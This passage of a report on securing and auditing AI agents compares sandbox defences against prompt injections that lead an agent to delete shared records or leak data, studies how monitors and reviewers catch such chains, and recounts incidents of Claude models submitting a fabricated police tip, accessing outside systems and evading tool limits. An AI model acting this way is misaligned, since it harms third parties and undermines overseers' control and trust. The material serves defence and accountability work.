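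| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simpler labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FlowSh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

On Terminal-Bench, 29 of FlowSh's 181 completed runs needed any approval. The loosest sandbox needed many approvals because the test required one for every shell command, including those that only read files. Many real harnesses skip the prompt for commands the user has already allowed, so FlowSh would probably reduce approvals by less in practice.

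The tests used an ideal approver, which rejected every action that an attack had influenced and approved everything else. With this approver, no attack succeeded under any of the defences, even the loosest sandbox, so these runs don't show how well FlowSh protects a tired user. But in 39 of the 45 attack runs, FlowSh's first request for approval concerned the attack itself, so a real user would have had less chance to get into the habit of approving requests.

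Kim and colleagues also ran the tests without an approver, so FlowSh blocked whatever would have needed approval. The attacks were severe, because once a planted instruction reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. None of the 40 attacks succeeded against FlowSh, compared with 3 of 39 against the standard sandbox and all 51 against the loosest. But FlowSh's completion rate fell to 58.8% on knowledge tasks and 61.8% on Terminal-Bench. It completed all 18 runs of knowledge tasks that used only trusted data, but just 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

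#### What the policy would miss

The policy addressed the two dangers posed by the attacks, which tried either to overwrite a protected file or to send out private data. It might not have stopped the deletion of the shared records. FlowSh checks a request's destination but not the operation requested, so it treats an upload and a deletion at the same storage service the same way. The policy also lets a command with only trusted inputs send private data anywhere, a form of robust declassification. If the agent had chosen the delete option by mistake, without reading anything untrusted, the request would have gone out. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy could catch private data leaving through the model's own mistakes, but would probably need more approvals.

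Cron starts the night job outside the sandbox, so FlowSh doesn't check the upload, even though `report.sh` keeps its label. The user could have the job table start the script through FlowSh, or add the table to the protected files so that an untrusted command can't change it without approval.

#### Ending background processes

FlowSh ends all of a command's processes when the command ends, so it never has to track a program that outlives its parent, and the label is final when FlowSh checks the file changes. FlowSh failed 86 Terminal-Bench runs, 44 of them on tasks that the loosest sandbox never completed either. Of the other 42, 21 failed because they needed a background process that FlowSh had ended.

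Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer than in the loosest sandbox, because each shell call was slower (412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78) and the agent called the model more often. They also used 17% to 55% more tokens.

### ContractWarden

*ContractWarden* (September 2026) asks the user to decide before the task starts. A language model suggests one of three rules for each file or folder on a list, and the user confirms or changes every suggestion:

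- **Allow** adds no restriction.
- **Deny** blocks access to the file.
- **No egress** lets a program read the file but bars it from the network afterwards.

The agent can't start until the rules are in the kernel. The no-egress restriction then spreads to child processes and through files, pipes and local sockets, and the task cannot remove it. The kernel checks each attempt to send data as well as each new connection, so a program can't avoid the restriction by connecting first and reading the file later.

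ContractWarden passed all 570 test runs, 30 for each of 19 properties. The properties came from the system's own threat model, so the result shows the rules work as designed on the paths they cover. In tests that did little except open and read files, ContractWarden added 12% to 13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a faster physical machine.

Under a no-egress rule on `sales.csv`, a program that has read the figures can't send the weekly report even to the user's own storage service, because ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations. But ContractWarden removes the task's rules once the agent's last process has exited, so a job that cron starts later could read `sales.csv` freely. The upload would then fail only if `report.sh` had picked up the restriction earlier, for instance because the agent read the sales figures before writing the script.

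### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to FlowSh's. It runs each command on a temporary copy of the files and holds the command's network requests at a proxy. It then translates the recorded system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a policy before any change takes effect. Because every file has its own label, Tether can allow an upload of `report.txt` and later block the same command after someone has copied private data into the file.

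The policy is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy, including that no sequence of permitted actions can send secret data off the machine. The proofs assume that Tether translates the system calls correctly. Tests with an adversarial agent revealed gaps in the translation, including missing support for hard links (second names for the same file), and repairs reduced the agent's success rate from 40% to zero.

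On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't mention, and a user might well want to know about that edit. Another 17 were stopped because of commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files whether or not it uses their contents.

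These figures cover only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks, so new tasks could produce more false alarms. Even at a false alarm rate of 4.7%, if one run in a thousand contained an attack, there would be about 47 false stops for each real one.

| | FlowSh | ContractWarden | Tether |
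|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | All files and servers a command uses, with one label for the command | Contact with listed files, through processes, files, pipes and local sockets | Labels on each file and on the agent's context |
| What it stops | File changes and network requests that break the policy | Access to denied files, and network use after reading restricted ones | Actions that break a policy on files, network use or administrator rights |
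| When a person decides | When an effect breaks the policy | Before the task starts | When writing the policy |
| What it leaves out | Background processes, and what a request asks a server to do | Unlisted files, permitted destinations, and any way to lift a restriction | The inner workings of databases and background jobs |

Tether can block what it doesn't model. Under its strictest rules, it would have stopped the agent from creating the cron entry. That would have prevented the deletion, but the user would have had no weekly report either.

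### Showing the chain to a reviewer

A person reviewing a request that a monitor holds often can't judge it from a single event. In an example from *Minos* (2026), a command that creates a scheduled task looks the same in a provenance graph during routine work and during an attack. A complete log of tool calls doesn't solve the problem, because it contains events and times but not the links between them (*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, 2026). For the upload, a prompt with the causal chain could read: "This request may delete shared files. The delete option comes from `report.sh`, which the agent wrote after reading a public web page."

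Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts of this kind. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
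|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the history. Linking the events may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked display than with the unlinked history, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either display. The deletion is such a case, since its chain runs from the web page through the script and the scheduler to the upload tool. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may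 be too short to describe such a chain and that a small diagram might work better.

The evidence is clearer for an automated monitor that uses the links directly. Hossain and colleagues' own monitor, which uses fixed rules to compare the chain with the user's instructions, detected 86.2% of the violations that could be recognised only from earlier steps. Without the links between files, it detected 60.0%, and the number of unsafe actions that went ahead rose from 6 to 18 in 120 runs. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested language models that monitor agents by reading transcripts. A package of hints that included provenance generally improved detection, but removing only the provenance graph made just one of three monitors worse.

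A display can also raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) says this happened in the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), with an interface designed to expose an agent's errors. Showing reviewers a causal chain carries the same risk if the tracker has added a false link or lost a true one. Hossain and colleagues propose showing reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to find out how often they notice, but nobody has yet reported such a test for agent approvals.

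## Using the record to assign responsibility

If nothing stops the upload tool's request, the people who share the folder find their records missing the next morning. An investigator must then trace the deletion back to the agent's session, then to whoever delegated the task, and finally to a person or organisation that can be held responsible.

### Working back from the deletion

The investigator should begin by copying the script, the job table and the logs, and asking the storage company to preserve its own records. A user who repairs `report.sh` before anyone has copied it destroys some of the best evidence. The remaining steps are:

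| Step | Question | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What disappeared, when and at whose request? | The service's log of the deletion and its retention rules | The storage company |
| 2 | Which machine sent the request? | A trace identifier or request hash that appears in both sides' records | The storage company and the user |
| 3 | Which program sent it, and what started that program? | Kernel events linking the connection to the upload tool, the night job and the job-table entry | The user's machine |
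| 4 | Which session wrote the instructions? | The tag on `report.sh` and its entry in the registry | The monitor |
| 5 | Where did the delete option come from? | The transcript and the labels on everything the model had read | The harness |
| 6 | Who delegated the task, and within what limits? | The user's request, permissions, approvals and any signed delegation record | The user and the authorization server |
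| 7 | Who answers for that person or agent? | Contracts, account records and the policies in force that day | The organisations involved |

Steps 2 to 4 mostly involve matching identifiers. Step 5 takes more judgement and may need a replay, because labels can only rule sources out.

Each step also has other possible explanations. A retention rule may have deleted the records, a second session may have edited the script, or the delete option may have come from the user's settings file. The finding should include only what the evidence supports. For example, if the tag on `report.sh` is missing, the investigator can report that the user's scheduled job sent the request, but not that the agent wrote the script.

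The person at the end of the chain should be able to see this evidence and challenge it. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential agent action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

### Causing, authorising, preventing and being liable

A party may be responsible in one sense of the word but not in another. Suppose the investigator finds that the help page recommended the delete option, the agent copied it into the script, and the user had given the agent credentials that allowed deletion.

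| Party | Did it contribute to the deletion? | Did it authorise the deletion? | Could it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the help page | Yes, if the agent would otherwise have left the option out | No | Perhaps, with a clearer warning |
| User | Yes, by providing the credentials | Only the report, although the credentials allowed more | Yes, with narrower credentials |
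| Company that supplies the agent | Yes, through the agent's choice | Depends on its terms and settings | Yes, by requiring approval for deletions |
| Storage company | Yes, by carrying out the request | It accepted a valid credential | Yes, by keeping deleted files for a few days |

Liability has no column because it is a legal conclusion. It depends on the contracts and applicable law, and a party can be liable without having caused or authorised the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Evidence about prevention comes mostly from outside the provenance graph and the delegation records, such as from earlier complaints about the same option.

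### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c the context in which it happened, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r the responsible component or chain, and σ the protection of the record against changes. An auditor needs all five.

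The policy verdict ν can be "comply", "violate" or, when the record lacks the necessary information, undetermined. Suppose the policy is "no deletion without the user's prior approval". If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot check any deletion against the policy, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this as a short proposition. The result is simple but useful to designers, who have to choose a log's fields before they know which questions an investigator will ask.

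They propose two measures for r. Attribution completeness (AC) is the fraction of actions for which the record contains the full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length of the chains that an auditor can recover. In the `report.sh` example, each of the six links between the agent and the deletion counts as one action. Action 1 requires link 1 in the record, action 2 requires links 1 and 2, and so on up to the deletion, which requires all six. The depth for each action is the number of links an auditor can trace backwards from it before the record breaks off.

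If link 3, from the files to the scheduled job, is missing, only actions 1 and 2 still have full chains:

AC = 2/6 ≈ 33%
ACD = (1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/6 = 1.5

With a complete record, AC would be 100% and ACD would be 3.5. The result depends heavily on which link is missing:

| Missing link | AC | Recovered depth for actions 1 to 6 | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 |
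| 1, agent to shell | 0% | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 |
| 3, files to scheduled job | 33% | 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| 6, service to deletion | 83% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0 | 2.5 |

A record without link 6 scores 83%, even though the one action it fails to trace is the deletion. A fairer score would give more weight to actions that cause harm or cannot be undone. The average depth is also hard to interpret alone, because losing the first link gives the same figure as losing the last. If computed only from the log, neither measure would detect a complete chain that leads to the wrong session.

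Nian and colleagues use four levels for σ: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only signed records let an outsider check the evidence without relying on the system that produced it. A transcript that the agent can edit is at the lowest level, however complete it is. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to leave logs unprotected.

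The chain in this example starts at the agent. If a full chain has to reach a person, a missing link between the session and its user reduces AC to zero, even if the tracker recorded everything else. That link is often missing. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, 28% of organisations said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. The figure is self-reported, so it measures organisations' confidence in their records more than how well those records work in an investigation.

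### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The paper also describes cases in which models ran commands on outside servers, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool.

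Claude's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about a homicide and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

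#### How Anthropic found it

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. They then found the submission in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The investigation therefore started with the agent and led to its effect. Tracing the tip back to the agent would have been much harder, because the form gave the police no name or contact details.

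The connection to Claude rests on Anthropic's log of the run and a submission, with a date and time, held by the police. Together, these separately held records are stronger evidence than either alone. But only Anthropic has records of the task, the instructions and the model's behaviour before the submission.

The search that led to the tip had started with more serious incidents. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed some transcripts of models that had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. The missed transcripts contained a fourth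 incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including the logs of sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, says the company next looked for less serious cases in which models had affected real websites. It also mentions a second route to discovery, in which the operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic about the models' use of it.

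#### Why it took so long

Seventy-two days passed between the tip and its discovery. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after the discovery, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). In its note, Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it shared the finding "as soon as our technical review was complete", as Bot Mutiny reports. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

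Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic searched cybersecurity tests first and looked for less serious behaviour later, which is consistent with a late discovery. That order doesn't show when anyone first examined this test's transcripts, or whether an earlier search had passed over them. The case does show that people learn nothing from a stored transcript until they look for the right kind of event. A simple alert whenever a test submits a form to a real website could have led Anthropic to the tip much sooner.

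#### Who was responsible, and what changed

Claude wrote and submitted the tip, so the cause is fairly simple to establish. Authorisation is less clear. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but ABC News quotes the company as admitting that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic could also have prevented the tip by cutting off internet access. In the earlier incidents, Anthropic and a testing partner both had that power. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between them had left the test environment connected to the internet.

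Anthropic judges that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. The judgement may well be right, but Anthropic ran the test and holds the transcript. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said the disclosures underlined the need for credible third-party verification. Signed transcripts would help by showing an outside reviewer that nobody had edited the text since the test.

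After the discovery, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models. It built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing, which is encouraging but gives little evidence of how they would handle new cases.

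### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. An ordinary coding agent that writes a weekly report is unlikely to count as high-risk.

| Provision of the AI Act | Duty | Does it require causal links? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime | No, only events relevant to risks and monitoring |
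| Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, triggers the report |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents | It prescribes no method for tracing them |

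Article 73 shortens the deadline to ten days after a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it also may not change the system in ways that could affect an evaluation of the causes. The Act therefore implies that somebody should investigate the causes, but a company could satisfy Article 12 with a log of separate events that doesn't connect a script to the job that runs it.

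The duties also start on different dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Under the original text, the duties for most high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

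The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. Good provenance records would help a supplier rebut this presumption. The directive covers data loss only if the data was not for professional use, so it wouldn't help colleagues who lost shared business records.

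California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't specify what an agent's log must contain. Rules for particular industries can also cover agents without mentioning them. For example, federal health privacy rules require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, whether a person or a program performs it. These rules, too, require logs of activity but not a record of what caused it.

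### Who should answer for a long chain

The law leaves room for disagreement about who is responsible when a chain passes through several agents and companies. One approach puts responsibility on the deployer. Surapani and colleagues describe the deployer as the organisation that configures the agent, selects its tools and provides its credentials, and say it "assumes operational responsibility". This approach gives the people who lost their records a single party to approach, and gives the deployer a reason to limit what the agent can do. But it can be unfair when the failure occurred in another company's service, and it doesn't help the people harmed if the deployer is a private user who can't pay for the damage.

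Another approach, which seems fairer, divides responsibility by contribution. The shares then depend on how finely the tracker happens to split the chain. Suppose the deletion needed the help page's advice, the agent's choice and the user's broad credentials. An equal division gives each a third. If the record instead divides the agent's part between a main agent and a sub-agent, there are four essential contributions, and the user's share falls to a quarter although the user did the same thing. Dividing responsibility this way also requires evidence of causes that most logs don't contain.

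In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as assigning responsibility and authority along with the task. They worry that a small misunderstanding can spread through a long chain if each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to check them, and they call for stricter "liability firebreaks" around irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

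A firebreak could require a named party either to accept responsibility for everything that follows or to stop and get new authority from the user. For the weekly report, it would naturally go just before the upload tool requests a deletion. The rest of the job could run as usual, but the deletion would wait until morning for the user's approval unless a company had agreed in advance to accept responsibility for it. The weakness is that someone has to identify the irreversible actions beforehand, and a deletion may be reversible at one storage service and permanent at another.

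It is most practical for outsiders who suffer harm to start with the deployer, because they then need to trace the request to only one organisation. The deployer can use the fuller record to recover money from others whose contribution it can prove. Firebreaks suit actions that are rare and hard to undo, since frequent stops would tire reviewers again.

### The costs of full records

A record detailed enough to trace an agent also reveals much about the people who use it. Transcripts can show what an employee asked, how often they needed help and when they stopped working. A manager could easily use records collected for accident investigations to judge employees' performance. Park notes that Anthropic's search now includes records of its own internal use of Claude. A reasonable safeguard is to let investigators open a transcript only for a stated incident, and to log each access.

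The records can also contain passwords, customer data and unpublished plans, which makes them worth stealing. Storing a hash in place of a secret still lets an investigator check whether two values match. But a plain hash of a short password offers little protection, because a thief can hash likely guesses and compare the results. A keyed hash is safer if the key is stored elsewhere.

Deleting records sooner reduces both risks but can destroy evidence. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the record of the false tip would have disappeared on 17 August, six weeks before anyone found it. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been too short for the January incident, which was discovered in August at the earliest. A sensible compromise is to keep labels, hashes and delegation records for years, and full transcripts for a shorter period that investigators can extend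 when they suspect a problem. Data protection law may still limit how long these records can be kept, since labels and delegation records can identify people too.

Finally, a detailed record can lead an organisation to blame whoever is easiest to trace. In the weekly-report example, that is the user, whose ID is on the script, the scheduled job and the storage request. An employee who approved the agent's command is just as easy to find, while the author of the help page and the designer of the approval prompt may not appear in the logs. The record of an approval should therefore include exactly what the person saw and what alternatives they had. If the prompt showed only `bash report.sh`, the approval is weak evidence that the employee agreed to delete anything.
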